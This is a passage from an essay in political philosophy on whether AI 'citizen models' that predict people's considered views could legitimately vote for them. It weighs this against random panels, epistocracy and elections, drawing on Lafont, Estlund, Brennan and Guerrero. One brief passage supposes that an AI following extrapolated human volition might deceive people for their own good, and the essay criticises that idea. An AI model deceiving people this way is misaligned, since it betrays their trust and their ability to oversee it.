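Goodin disagrees with where this draws the line, arguing in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020) that deference isn't blind if people use their own judgment to decide whom to follow. For example, passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain because they can see that somebody has to coordinate the evacuation.

Goodin's most relevant example is a Deliberative Poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived opposed to a president chosen by two thirds of Parliament, which they called a "politician's republic", but left preferring it to a direct election. They had realized that only political parties could run a national campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. No party had ever held the two thirds of Parliament needed to choose a president alone. Someone who watched the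 poll on television and had started with the same opinion could reasonably change it too. Goodin describes this as deferring to your "better-informed counterpart", meaning that you infer how your own views would have changed if you had taken part.

Lafont could accept this example, because the viewer heard the argument and could judge it. Goodin himself says nobody may demand such deference from people who aren't persuaded.

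But Lafont goes too far in saying that people have no more reason to think a panel's majority shares their values than to think its minority does. Suppose a representative panel splits 65 to 35, and Maya knows nothing that sets her apart from its members. If she had taken part, she would have had a 65% chance of ending up in the majority, which gives her some reason to think the majority shares her values. If the split were 52 to 48, she would have almost no reason to think so. If she were a farmer and most of the farmers on the panel had voted with the minority, she would have good reason to think the minority shares her values instead. The objection is therefore strongest for close decisions and for people who know they are unusual.

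Lafont comes close to conceding this when discussing elections. Goodin imagines a citizen who accepts majority rule because of a proof that, under certain conditions, it gives each person their way as often as possible. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. It seems similar reasoning could apply to the majority of a random panel.

Another reply is that people remain in control if they authorized the panel and can take its power back. Lafont attributes this view to Jane Mansbridge and answers that citizens who handed every decision to a dictator wouldn't be living in a democracy just because they could change their minds later.

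A milder reply is that legitimacy comes in degrees and from several sources, such as equal treatment, good results and a chance to be heard. A panel could then be partly legitimate even if most people had no say in its decision. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* (2020), Lafont also accepts that legitimacy has more than one source, but argues that even excellent decisions would alienate citizens who couldn't tell whether they could accept the reasons for them. Thinking in degrees seems more useful for comparing real institutions, since all of them fall short somewhere, while Lafont's test is better suited to identifying the least legitimate ones.

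The last reply is that elections require deference too, because 40% of voters may have to obey a law they opposed. Lafont answers that these voters don't have to regard the law as legitimate merely because a majority supported it. They can demand reasons, challenge the law in court if it touches their basic rights, and try to change other people's minds. Even if they lose in court, they learn the reasons for the ruling and can challenge those reasons next time.

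Goodin points out that when people disagree about justice, no institution can make the law match everyone's view of it. He argues that Lafont is in practice asking people to endorse the process and not each result. He seems right, and in *A militant defence of democracy* (2020) Lafont accepts that a wrong decision can still be legitimate. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people have good reason to trust a process and a real chance to reopen its decisions.

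### From a panel of strangers to a model of oneself

Lafont's test could support using citizen models. The test is whether a person has reason to expect a decision to match the conclusion they would reach on reflection, and designers would build a citizen model to produce such decisions. If Ana's model had correctly predicted her considered views on 20 earlier questions, she would have a better reason to trust it than to trust 500 strangers. She could also read its answer and correct it, which she can't do with a stranger on a panel.

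However, the models tested so far were poor at telling individuals apart, and none has such a record. On the question of space resources, Ana would have little reason to expect a match other than the model being labelled as hers.

The name could make matters worse. Lafont worries that people won't notice when a panel stops resembling them, and it would be much harder to notice that a model had stopped resembling Ana if it wrote in her style and quoted her emails.

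Even a perfect model would determine only Ana's own vote, but she would have to obey the overall result. Suppose the models give 45% of their votes to the trust for future generations, 30% to equal shares and 25% to first use. Ana's model correctly voted for equal shares, so she is on the losing side. After an ordinary election, she could ask her neighbors why they voted for the trust, but here the neighbors whose models chose it may never have thought about it.

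Lafont says that people who impose a law on others owe them a justification that addresses their actual views. In this case, there may be hardly anyone to give that justification. If only 15% of actual people favor the trust, at least two thirds of those counted as its supporters don't support it. After a minipublic, by contrast, several hundred people believe what they concluded and can explain it to their families.

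The system could publish the models' arguments, but these might not explain the votes, just as the simulated Korean debates mostly didn't explain why agents changed sides. And if the arguments could persuade people, the government could distribute them and hold an ordinary vote instead.

The sample proposal would also deprive Ana of what Lafont offers people who lose, because nobody could reopen a permanent rule. This serious objection would apply equally to a permanent rule passed by referendum. Modeling adds the possibility that the people on the winning side don't agree with the result either.

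### Would agree and does agree

A person actually endorses a decision if they accept it, and hypothetically endorses it if they would accept it under better conditions, such as after learning the facts. For Lafont, the key question is whether the actual public or the hypothetical one should rule, and she answers that "Democracies are stuck with the people they have".

She says that government decisions should answer to considered opinion rather than to whatever people currently think, and her definition of political blindness refers to what people would conclude on reflection. But she wants the actual public to do the reflecting.

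Lafont's example is a dispute with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who worries that politicians will exploit public anger after a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences. He would have a commission of experts and ordinary citizens oversee sentencing. She replies that no amount of manipulation is likely to bring back the death penalty in European countries where nearly everyone now rejects it, so the best protection against manipulation is a persuaded public.

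She may be right about what protects a law once people accept it, but laws sometimes pass before most people are persuaded. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most people wanted to keep it, and public opinion turned against it later. But those who disagreed could still vote out the politicians responsible and campaign to reverse the decision.

Under Yudkowsky's rule for friends, Fred's disagreement settles the matter once he has heard the argument. This rule favors actual endorsement, but Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence go further, and his proposal suggests two reasons. The first is moral growth, since an AI that could act only on what people readily accept would have left slavery alone in a society that approved of it. The second is that the AI would stop when its predictions became too unreliable.

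Neither reason permits today's citizen models to do the same. They have no proven way to detect when their predictions about where years of reflection would lead are wrong, and their owners may have a stake in the result, as a meddling friend might. For now, the rule for friends seems right for these models too.

The slavery example also shows the limit of that rule. Even if a slaveholder has heard the arguments and still disagrees, his opinion doesn't decide whether other people should remain slaves. Likewise, if Ana reads her model's case for the trust and rejects it, that settles how to count her vote but not who should own the stars. She may still have to live with a result she dislikes.

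Ana's objection should therefore override her model's prediction. If the system's operators could dismiss her objection by saying that she hasn't reflected enough and that the model represents a better-informed Ana, nothing she said could ever count against the model, and the chance to correct it would serve no purpose.

### Consenting to a process that nobody can inspect

People often consent to things they can't inspect. Few airline passengers understand a jet engine, but they know that most flights land safely, that inspectors check the aircraft and that they can choose not to fly. Citizen models have no such record of predicting what people would decide on reflection, and the sample proposal gives nobody a way to opt out. Citizens would therefore have a greater need than passengers to see how the system works.

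There would be a lot to see, because the outcome depends on choices made by designers as well as on people's views. An example from Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, works well for space resources. Suppose seven models rank the three rules:

| Number of models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Equal shares | Trust | First use |
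| 2 | Trust | First use | Equal shares |
| 1 | First use | Trust | Equal shares |

If the system counts only first choices, equal shares wins with four votes out of seven. If it gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the trust wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are reasonable, and they would produce different winners even if every model were perfectly accurate. Anyone deciding whether to accept the result therefore has to know which method the designers chose and why.

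Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no single collective will for a machine to discover. They want designers to make their choices explicit, so that people can judge them and, where appropriate, consent to them. They also argue that people must be able to recognize themselves in a picture of the public before they can consent to power based on it.

They propose a tool that asks people open-ended questions, prompts them to reflect and has a language model summarize where they agree and disagree. They rate polls as interpretable, the Habermas Machine as somewhat interpretable and their own tool as not interpretable. To their credit, they would use it only to help a public understand itself, and they warn against using such systems to make binding decisions.

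Revel and Pénigaud also see a danger in a system that seems to represent people perfectly. If officials believe that a machine knows exactly what the public wants, they can dismiss anyone who objects as mistaken about their own wishes. When a representative is openly a separate person, voters can still say, "That isn't what I want." Revel and Pénigaud mention Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer decides who will govern the country after briefly interviewing one citizen, a step the sample proposal wouldn't need.

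### What makes losers accept a result

Whether people ought to accept a decision is different from whether they will. James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people outside a citizens' assembly were more likely to accept its outcome if they saw the members as being like them, even after the researchers accounted for whether people liked the outcome. That is encouraging for citizen models, which are supposed to resemble the people they speak for more closely than any panel could.

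Lafont points out that people wanted more than an assembly of ordinary citizens. They wanted it to include enough members who shared whatever trait was relevant to the issue, and also members from the opposing camp. So they may care about a fair contest as well as about having members like themselves. Models could represent both camps, but losers might not regard a contest between simulations as fair.

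Evidence from work on AI-assisted decisions is suggestive but mixed. People liked the Habermas Machine's statements after helping to shape them, while respondents in the German survey expected AI to make deliberation worse. Neither result shows how people react when a model votes on their behalf and they lose.

With residents' agreement, a city could test this by letting them divide a small but real budget. It could randomly assign neighborhoods to decide by ordinary vote, random panel or citizen models. In some of the neighborhoods using models, residents could see and change their predicted votes before the count. Researchers could then ask the losers whether they accepted the result and, more usefully, count how many petitioned to overturn it.

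High acceptance wouldn't prove that the process was legitimate. Goodin notes that people should comply for good reasons, not because a clever design has fooled them. If residents accepted the models' decision only because they thought a computer couldn't be biased, their acceptance should fall once they learned that a different way of counting would have changed the winner. Researchers could test this by telling some of the residents who lost.

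### What to check before counting a modeled vote

A person should be able to see their model's vote before it counts, the evidence behind it, and how the system will combine it with everyone else's. Ana needs to know that her model chose equal shares, which of her statements it relied on, and which parts were guesses, not just that it participated.

She should also be able to change her own vote easily, without having to prove that the model made a mistake. She needs a way to challenge the overall result before people who must answer her objections and can order a recount or a new vote.

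Withdrawing should be just as easy. Ana should be able to vote for herself, leave her ballot blank or forbid anyone to model her, without losing anything else. If her views change after the count, she should get a later chance to help reverse the decision.

These rights protect people only if they use them. On Habermolt, hardly anyone revised what their agent had written, and silence could mean agreement or inattention. The organizers should publish separate totals for votes people cast themselves, votes they checked and approved, and votes nobody looked at. Lafont describes a similar problem with panels. If 65% of voters would support a recommendation on its merits, and people with no opinion follow the panel and raise the total to 80%, opponents face a majority that looks much stronger than it is.

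An audit could show whether people who never looked at their predicted votes would endorse them. Suppose a rule wins by 52% to 48%, but 80% of people never looked at their predicted votes, and those votes split the same way. The organizers randomly select 1,000 of these people and pay them to study the issue and check their predicted votes. If 150 switch from support to opposition and 50 switch the other way, support in this group falls from 52% to 42%. If everyone who hadn't looked shifted at the same rate, total support would fall to 44% and the rule would fail.

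## Judging whether modeled participation is rule by the knowledgeable

An audit can show whether people accept a system's corrections, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correction. Whoever decides has political power, so critics might call modeled participation a disguised epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to those judged more knowledgeable. If they are right, the objections to epistocracy also apply to modeled participation. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among theorists of democracy is that nobody can justify epistocracy, because people reasonably disagree about who knows best and those who know best may share a bias.

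### Forms of epistocracy

Jason Brennan, who doubted that voters could choose aims without knowing social science, is the best-known defender of epistocracy. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King*, a draft passage from his book *Against Democracy*, lists five forms:

| Form | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Restricted suffrage | Only people who show enough political knowledge may vote |
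| Plural voting | Everyone has a vote, and more knowledgeable people have extra ones |
| Enfranchisement lottery | A few thousand people picked at random may vote, but only after studying and discussing the choices |
| Epistocratic veto | Laws pass democratically, but a body with restricted membership can block them |
| Simulated oracle | Everyone votes and takes a quiz, and the result depends on what they know |

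John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting in the 19th century, with extra votes for the educated. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the lottery, which is close to a minipublic with the power to decide. Brennan claims that some form of rule by the knowledgeable would probably beat democracy, and that if it did, we should adopt it. He doesn't claim to have shown that any of them would, since nobody has tried the most promising ones.

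### How the oracle would work

Brennan's draft describes the oracle as a way of weighting votes. In a newspaper article, Brennan (2016) describes something different, a calculation of what the public would support if it knew more. He now calls this enlightened preference voting and considers it probably the best form of epistocracy. He explains the procedure in Invesco's *Game Changers*, an interview on an investment company's website:

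1. Everyone may vote, including children.
2. Each voter says what they want.
3. Each voter gives demographic information, such as income, race, religion, job and education.
4. Each voter answers about 40 questions on basic political facts.
5. The government removes the names and publishes the data.
6. Statisticians estimate what a public with the same demographics would have chosen with a perfect score, and that choice wins.

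This is the regression method that Bartels and Althaus used for research, but here its results would have the force of law. Any statistician could repeat the calculation because the data are public, which wouldn't be possible with a citizen model built from private emails.

The oracle also avoids an obvious defect of voting tests, which is that they overrepresent groups whose members are more likely to pass. Suppose a country is half rich and half poor, and 60% of the rich pass the test but only 30% of the poor do. If only those who pass may vote, two thirds of the voters are rich. Under the oracle, rich and poor each still make up half of the simulated public.

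Brennan wants small trials before anyone relies on the oracle. At a minimum, he would use it to tell voters how they would have voted if they had known the answers. He also thinks using it to decide elections would improve campaigns, because parties would have to appeal to an informed public.

### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy", thinks the case for it rests on three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore have authority over the rest. He accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006).

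In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) points out that a doctor's right to treat you comes mainly from your consent, but most people have never consented to their government. Political authority therefore needs some other basis, and knowledge alone can't be it. Otherwise, if one religion happened to be true, its followers would be entitled to rule everyone who doubted it.

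Estlund argues instead that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Qualified views include many that are mistaken, but not those that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race should rule another. An atheist's objection to rule by Catholics would count even if Catholicism were true. Estlund doesn't say exactly which views qualify, and a narrow enough definition would let almost any ruler pass the test.

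Estlund still thinks good decisions matter, because if fairness were all we wanted, we could settle elections with a coin toss. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is better than chance and people with very different views can accept it. A more accurate procedure may exist, but it has no authority if qualified people can reasonably doubt its accuracy.

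Brennan replies that his argument rests on the principle that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, so he doesn't need to show that experts should be bosses. *Finding the Epistocrats* describes the comparison behind this argument, which is that if a defendant has a right to a competent jury, citizens have a right to a competent electorate. This is a better argument than the one Estlund attacks, but it would do little to support the sample proposal. It might justify refusing to let an ignorant public impose a permanent rule on everyone, but, as Brennan acknowledges, it doesn't show what would justify anyone else's power, including a machine's.

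### What knowledgeable people may have in common

Estlund also worries that education may come with hidden biases. Researchers can adjust for race, class and gender because they have learned that these matter, but there may be other biases that nobody has thought of yet. His objection requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a bias, and he doesn't claim to know of one.

Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposed letting a statistical model of informed opinion decide elections, replies that critics who object that the model may omit a relevant trait are demanding certainty. Ordinary elections may also misrepresent the public, through low turnout or badly drawn districts, and we don't call them all illegitimate. If critics can name a missing trait, statisticians should add it to the model.

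He is right that a mere possibility of bias isn't enough. But Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, describe a bias that seems likely and would be hard to remove. Since one vote almost never changes the result, the people who learn about politics anyway are often those who enjoy confirming what they already believe. A knowledge test would therefore tend to select ideologues.

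Ingham and Wiens compare this with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still be at higher risk than people who don't, because they were at higher risk to begin with. Likewise, suppose apathetic voters choose the better option 60% of the time and ideologues 45% of the time when neither group knows much. If learning the facts raises anyone's rate by ten percentage points, informed ideologues will choose the better option 55% of the time, still less often than apathetic voters who learned nothing.

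Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no general reason to expect better decisions from voters who pass a test, though they don't conclude that universal suffrage makes better ones either. They mainly criticize restricted suffrage, but the oracle has a version of the same problem, as the example of trusting and suspicious people showed.

Ahlstrom-Vij's partial answer, which draws on John Zaller's work, is that informed partisans are mostly good at finding politicians who share their values, so the estimate reflects values people already hold. That seems plausible for someone who already leans toward a party, but the model may assign a leaning to someone who has none.

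### Whether a modeled vote is a weighted vote

The best reason to deny that modeled participation is epistocracy is that nobody gets extra votes. In the sample proposal, a professor of space law and someone who knows nothing about asteroids would each have one model and one vote. The system would start from each person's values and weigh them equally. Ahlstrom-Vij defends his own proposal this way and says Brennan is wrong to call such a system epistocratic.

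He also argues that correcting people's votes respects what they want. Suppose someone votes to cut immigration only because they think it will help the economy, then learns that it will do the opposite. They would regret their vote in a way they wouldn't regret a stranger's. Ahlstrom-Vij infers that they never really preferred the policy. He answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that a vote affects everyone, so correcting it isn't like making someone wear a seat belt for their own good.

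The example is convincing because the voter has a clear goal and one mistaken belief. But people feel regret after they have seen and accepted their mistake, so a model that corrects the vote in advance is predicting regret that the voter has not yet felt.

Equality can also mean that each person's answer has the same effect on the result, and by that standard the oracle does badly. A simple version would draw a straight line through people's answers and read off support at the top quiz score. Suppose a third of voters get every question right, a third get half right and a third get none right. If H, M and L are the levels of support in these three groups, the estimate of informed support is

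(5/6)H + (1/3)M − (1/6)L

The high scorers' answers count most, and the low scorers' answers count against the policies they support. If the low scorers' support for a policy rises by six points, the estimate falls by one, because raising the left end of the line lowers the right end. Real models use curves and many traits, so the weights would be different, but it is hard to call a system equal if voting for a policy can make it less likely to be adopted.

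A citizen model could avoid this problem by starting from Ana's own statements, but it would still have to learn from somebody how information changes minds. If its designers trained it on deliberative polls, the few thousand people who took part in those polls would influence the estimates for everyone else.

### Two groups of equal size

Even if every person's corrected vote counts once, the corrections can decide the outcome. Suppose 1,000 rural voters and 1,000 urban voters in a region vote on replacing several small hospitals with one large one in the city. The plan is supported by 20% of rural voters and 65% of urban voters, so it fails with 42.5%.

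The system then estimates what everyone would think if they knew how patients fare in large and small hospitals and what each costs to run. Rural support rises by 30 points. Urban voters tend to know these facts already, so their support doesn't change. The plan now passes with 57.5%.

Suppose the designers had instead defined an informed voter as someone who knows how long ambulances take and how often snow closes the roads. Rural voters already know this, but urban voters don't, and modeling them as if they did would lower their support by 30 points.

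| | Rural support | Urban support | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes as cast | 20% | 65% | 42.5% |
| Corrected for survival rates and costs | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Corrected for ambulances and roads | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |

Every voter counts once in each of the three rows, and both sets of facts are true and relevant. A 30-point shift among half the population moves the total by 15 points, so it can reverse any vote in which the losing side has more than 35%.

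The first correction isn't necessarily unfair. If rural voters wrongly believed that small hospitals save more lives, the correction may have given them what they wanted. We should expect unequal corrections if some people know less than others. Althaus found the largest corrections among high-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as evidence that the quizzes work, because other research also finds that these groups know less about politics.

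But the same pattern would appear if the quizzes favored the kind of knowledge educated city people have. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model preserves knowledge from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry, because it holds income, race and similar traits constant. That works only if the well-informed members of each group have had the same experiences as the rest. A well-informed rural voter who lives beside the main road, for example, may never have waited for an ambulance in the snow.

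### Who sets the standard

Quiggin (2017), in *Against epistocracy*, asks who would decide which people are well informed, and who would choose those deciders. Brennan takes the problem seriously, because political parties would have a strong incentive to rig a quiz that could win them an election. One of his answers is to use an existing test, such as the American citizenship exam, which would be harder to rig but has no questions about hospitals or asteroids.

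His other answer is to pay 500 randomly chosen citizens to spend a weekend or a week writing the 40 questions. Brennan compares voters to a student who is failing chemistry but knows which topics are on the syllabus. Voters may not know the unemployment rate, but they know that an informed voter should. Having citizens write the quiz is a good way to keep parties from controlling it, but it works less well for unfamiliar subjects, where people may not know what to ask. For example, they may not know the principle that someone who claims a resource must leave enough for others.

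Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the choice of questions matters less than it seems, since people who know one kind of political fact tend to know others. That is probably true of general quizzes about government. But Brennan's examples of possible questions include the price of a bus ticket across town, and people who know that can't always name a foreign leader.

Someone also has to choose which traits the model holds constant. When Ahlstrom-Vij added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to his analysis of the EU referendum, the shift toward Remain shrank from 5.1 points to 2.5. When he removed party and union membership instead, it grew to 6.3. If support for Remain had started at 47%, it would have risen to 49.5% with the first change and 53.3% with the second. He sensibly suggests averaging the results of all reasonable models, but someone still has to decide which models are reasonable.

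In the sample proposal, the standard could easily favor one of the three rules. A course on the economics of mining would probably make first use look better, while a course on the history of colonial land claims would make it look worse. If Ana came to accept more inequality after a year of economics, the designers would have to decide whether she had learned something or had only adopted her teachers' outlook. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, suggests that the biggest problem with epistocracy may be that we don't know enough to make it work well, and the designers of a citizen model would face the same difficulty.

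Modeled participation has the feature of epistocracy that Estlund objects to, even though it isn't weighted voting. It takes power from people on the grounds that they know too little and gives some of it to whoever decides what counts as knowing enough.

### Aspirations as the standard

An argument about training AI offers one possible standard. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, say that developers shouldn't align AI with people's present preferences, because these often conflict with what the same people say they want. For example, people say they value honesty in an AI system but tend to reward answers that agree with them. Preferences can also keep bad institutions going. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and 53% of Europeans said that political connections are the only way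 to succeed in business. They regard such attitudes as sensible responses to bad institutions, but think an AI that adopted them would help keep those institutions in place.

One proposal is to train AI to be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the local majority prefers, and otherwise to adapt to people's different values. The stated justification for the fixed requirements is that each can be judged by something other than opinion. We can check a factual claim against the world and a business plan against its results, but there is no such check on how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

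Like the distinction between means and ends, this would let a system correct Ana's forecasts but not how much inequality she accepts. The system could still settle very little. Kazeev and Phan accept that someone has to choose which results count as success, and that people can legitimately disagree about this choice because of their values. In the hospital vote, the results that count could be lives saved, travel time or whether small towns survive.

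Their floor can't simply become a test for votes, either. It makes sense for an AI system to refuse to help someone break the law, but voting is how citizens change the law. Kazeev and Phan are writing about how AI should behave. Using their argument to justify letting AI replace people's votes would require the step from expertise to authority that Estlund rejects.

Kazeev and Phan also criticize CEV because its standard is still what people would want, even if those people are idealized. A system following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of some well-meant deceptions. Kazeev and Phan would rule that out regardless of the extrapolation's result. By their standard of honesty, a citizen model should at least describe its output as an estimate of Ana's view and not as her vote.

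### If the AI is demonstrably more accurate

Estlund already grants that some people know better, so greater accuracy alone wouldn't answer his objection. Public proof of that accuracy could help. Suppose an AI system reached the right verdict in 95% of criminal trials and juries in 85%, and everyone could check the verdicts against later DNA evidence. After enough trials, people would struggle to find a reasonable ground for doubting the system's accuracy, although they could still object that it couldn't explain itself or that nobody could hold it responsible.

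The same could happen with forecasts. If a system had predicted the effects of hundreds of policies better than any rival, and equally well for rural and urban areas, ignoring it would look less reasonable for a voter each year. Hidden bias would also be less of a worry, because tests on each group could reveal it. But no later evidence can show which rule for the galaxy is just, and nobody has yet reached the reflective verdicts that a citizen model is supposed to predict.

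*Authority and Expertise* adds a condition that doesn't depend on what everyone could accept. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for people's unreliability, so it is justified only if a policy of obeying the expert doesn't reintroduce similar problems. People who are bad at judging policies may also be bad at judging which AI system to obey. A company's assurance that its model understands them wouldn't help them choose, but a public record of forecasts would.

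### If people choose their own correction

Estlund's objection is weakest when people decide how a system may correct them. Ana might tell her model to use forecasts from two organizations she trusts, leave her values unchanged, and return a blank ballot if the forecasts disagree. Her relationship to the model would then be much like a patient's to a doctor, and its right to act for her would come from her consent.

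Her neighbors couldn't reasonably complain that she had chosen a poor adviser. Ben might choose his church or his party, as many voters already do. But some people would choose advisers who always agree with them, so their votes would be no better informed than before. Designers could prevent this by approving only certain advisers, but then they would be setting the standard again.

Most people might not choose a standard of correction. Very few Habermolt users corrected what their agents had written, and choosing a standard is a more abstract task. If 80% of people kept the default setting, whoever wrote it would control how their votes were corrected. A blank ballot would be a safer default than a guess, because the system would correct only the votes of people who had asked it to.

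## Choosing between elected representatives, random panels and AI extrapolation

If Ana's model returns a blank ballot, somebody still has to decide who owns the asteroids. Elected representatives could do it, or a panel chosen by lot, or a system that extrapolates everyone's verdicts. All three have serious faults, so pointing out the faults of one doesn't tell us much until we compare it with the others. Seven criteria seem to matter most:

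- how much the method asks of ordinary citizens;
- how accurately it finds their considered views;
- whether it treats them as equals;
- how well it resists capture, in which a narrow group bends decisions to its own advantage;
- whether anyone has to answer for a bad decision;
- whether people can correct a mistake afterwards;
- how much money and time it takes.

### How voters who know little can remove a failing government

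In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that voters don't have to pick the best policy in advance, which makes low quiz scores less damning. They describe democracy as a way of correcting errors. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, and the next government can reverse its policies. On this view, they write, rational ignorance "does not matter much".

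A simple model shows how little voters need to know. Suppose half of all new governments are good, half are bad, and none of them changes while in office. If voters remove good governments at a rate g and bad ones at a rate b, the share of the time they have a good government is, in the long run,

b / (b + g)

Voters who remove 30% of good governments and 60% of bad ones make a lot of mistakes, but they have a good government two thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they tossed a coin.

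### Droughts, recessions and sharks

Elections correct errors only if voters remove bad governments more often than good ones. Achen and Bartels (2004), in *Blind Retrospection*, found that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November.

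The shark result has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016), Fowler and Hall examined all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. In the counties where attacks happened, the president's party lost about half a point, which could easily be chance. They also applied the New Jersey method to nearly 600 state results from elections with no shark attacks, and found an "effect" at least as large in 32% of them. *Just when you thought it was safe to go back* (2019) quotes a reply in which Fowler and Hall say that Achen and Bartels now limit their claim to New Jersey in 1916.

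But the broader argument doesn't depend on shark attacks, as Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* points out. Achen and Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* that most people vote by party loyalty and social identity, and that economic swings the government didn't cause often decide close elections. Voters may sometimes be right to punish a government after events it didn't cause. They can learn from a flood whether officials had prepared for one, but they learn much less about their own government from a worldwide recession.

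Suppose luck decides half of all elections, like a coin toss, and voters judge as before in the other half. Voters then remove 40% of good governments and 55% of bad ones, and have a good government 58% of the time instead of 67%. Blind punishment therefore makes elections worse at correcting errors, but they still do better than chance unless luck decides all of them.

### Decisions that no later election can undo

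The model relies on a long series of elections. A permanent rule is decided only once, and if it turns out badly, voters can remove the people who made it but not the rule itself.

Goldstein and Salib think error correction will matter more in the far future, because there will be more uncertainty about policy and bad policies could become entrenched for longer. That is a good argument against permanent rules, but it doesn't help anyone decide which rule to choose.

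Their plan for space is also hard to reconcile with it. They favor clear property rights to medium-sized parcels, possibly for whoever arrives first. Trade would then move resources to the people who could use them best, and governments could break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But property is hard to take back once its owners are rich enough to defend it, and a company that controls another star system would be much harder to break up than an oil company.

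Goldstein and Salib are also skeptical of the long reflection. At 3% annual growth, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to spend 200 years preparing for changes on that scale would have to prevent them in the meantime, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If the long reflection just means that people keep debating their values, liberal societies have done that for centuries.

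This seems too harsh on a more limited delay. Governments could wait 200 years before granting permanent ownership of other stars without stopping growth on Earth, and could issue temporary mining licenses in the meantime.

Goldstein and Salib's criticism of handing the reflection to a superintelligent AI is harder to answer. The AI might do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour and reach conclusions that most people reject. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI had to argue its case like anyone else, it might persuade hardly anybody. The same choice arises whenever citizen models disagree with the actual citizens.

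### Lawmaking by lot

The philosopher Alex Guerrero (2014) argues in *Against Elections* that choosing lawmakers by lot would be better than electing them. He thinks voters know too little to tell whether their representatives are solving problems, which leaves representatives free to serve wealthy interests. In a Rutgers University interview, *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he adds that elections encourage voters to caricature the other side and follow politics as a horse race.

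Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of his 2024 book, describes the system he proposes. The United States would have 20 national legislatures of 450 people, each responsible for a single subject, such as water quality. Members would serve three years, with a third leaving each year. They would hear from experts, advocates and people affected by a policy, then deliberate and vote on laws. Each would earn $100,000 a year or 10% more than their usual income, whichever was higher.

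The proposal addresses Downs's problem by giving each member one vote in 450, a salary and three years to study one subject, while everyone else can get on with their lives. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), another review of the book, reports Guerrero's estimate that a person would have roughly a 12% chance of serving in some such body during their lifetime. Guerrero considers this more meaningful than a vote that almost never decides an election. But the 20 national legislatures would take in only 3,000 people a year, or 180,000 over 60 years, less than 0.1% of American adults, so nearly all of that 12% chance would have to come from other bodies.

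Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati reply in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that giving citizens an equal chance of power doesn't give them equal power. As Pénigaud de Mourgues reconstructs their argument in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, the winners of even a fair lottery impose their decisions on everyone else. Voters in an election, by contrast, choose between competing programs and together limit what their representatives can do until the next election. Lafont and Urbinati also accuse supporters of lotteries of assuming that citizens are much more alike than they are, since only then could a few hundred people stand in for everybody.

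A random panel can include people who disagree, roughly in proportion to their numbers. But Lafont and Urbinati are right that the rest of the public loses a power it now has. Greene worries that mass movements would have no outlet, because the next panel would be drawn at random regardless of what the public had been demanding. Guerrero answers that people could still protest, petition and organize. Boston Review's reviewer asks why panel members should listen to the public if its ignorance was the reason for taking away its vote.

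### Bribes, lobbyists and people who say no

Choosing members by lottery has the advantage of removing the need for campaign money. However, Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, point out that it also removes the hope of re-election, which gives politicians a reason not to anger voters. A member who is leaving in three years could support a company's bill and take a well-paid job there afterwards. Longer terms would give lobbyists more time to build relationships with members, while shorter ones would make members depend on civil servants, who know more and can wait for them to leave.

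Landa and Pevnick also doubt that the good behavior of deliberative polls would carry over to panels with real power, since nobody has much reason to corrupt a panel that only gives advice. If a 500-member panel could assign the asteroid belt, bribing 251 members at $10 million each would cost about $2.5 billion, which a mining company or a government might consider cheap. They accept that no existing data can settle whether lotteries or elections are easier to capture, because no country has replaced elections with lotteries.

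Refusals can also make a random panel less representative. Organizers can replace a 40-year-old nurse who declines with another 40-year-old nurse, but the replacement may be more confident, more interested in politics or more willing to take risks. Punishing members for misconduct would discourage bribery but also scare off cautious people, making the panel less typical. The generous pay Guerrero proposes would help, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who can't leave a sick parent or close a small business for three years.

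### How far off a panel of 500 could be

Suppose nobody refuses, and a share s of the public would support a rule after the same study as the panel. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between a random panel of n people and the public, is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

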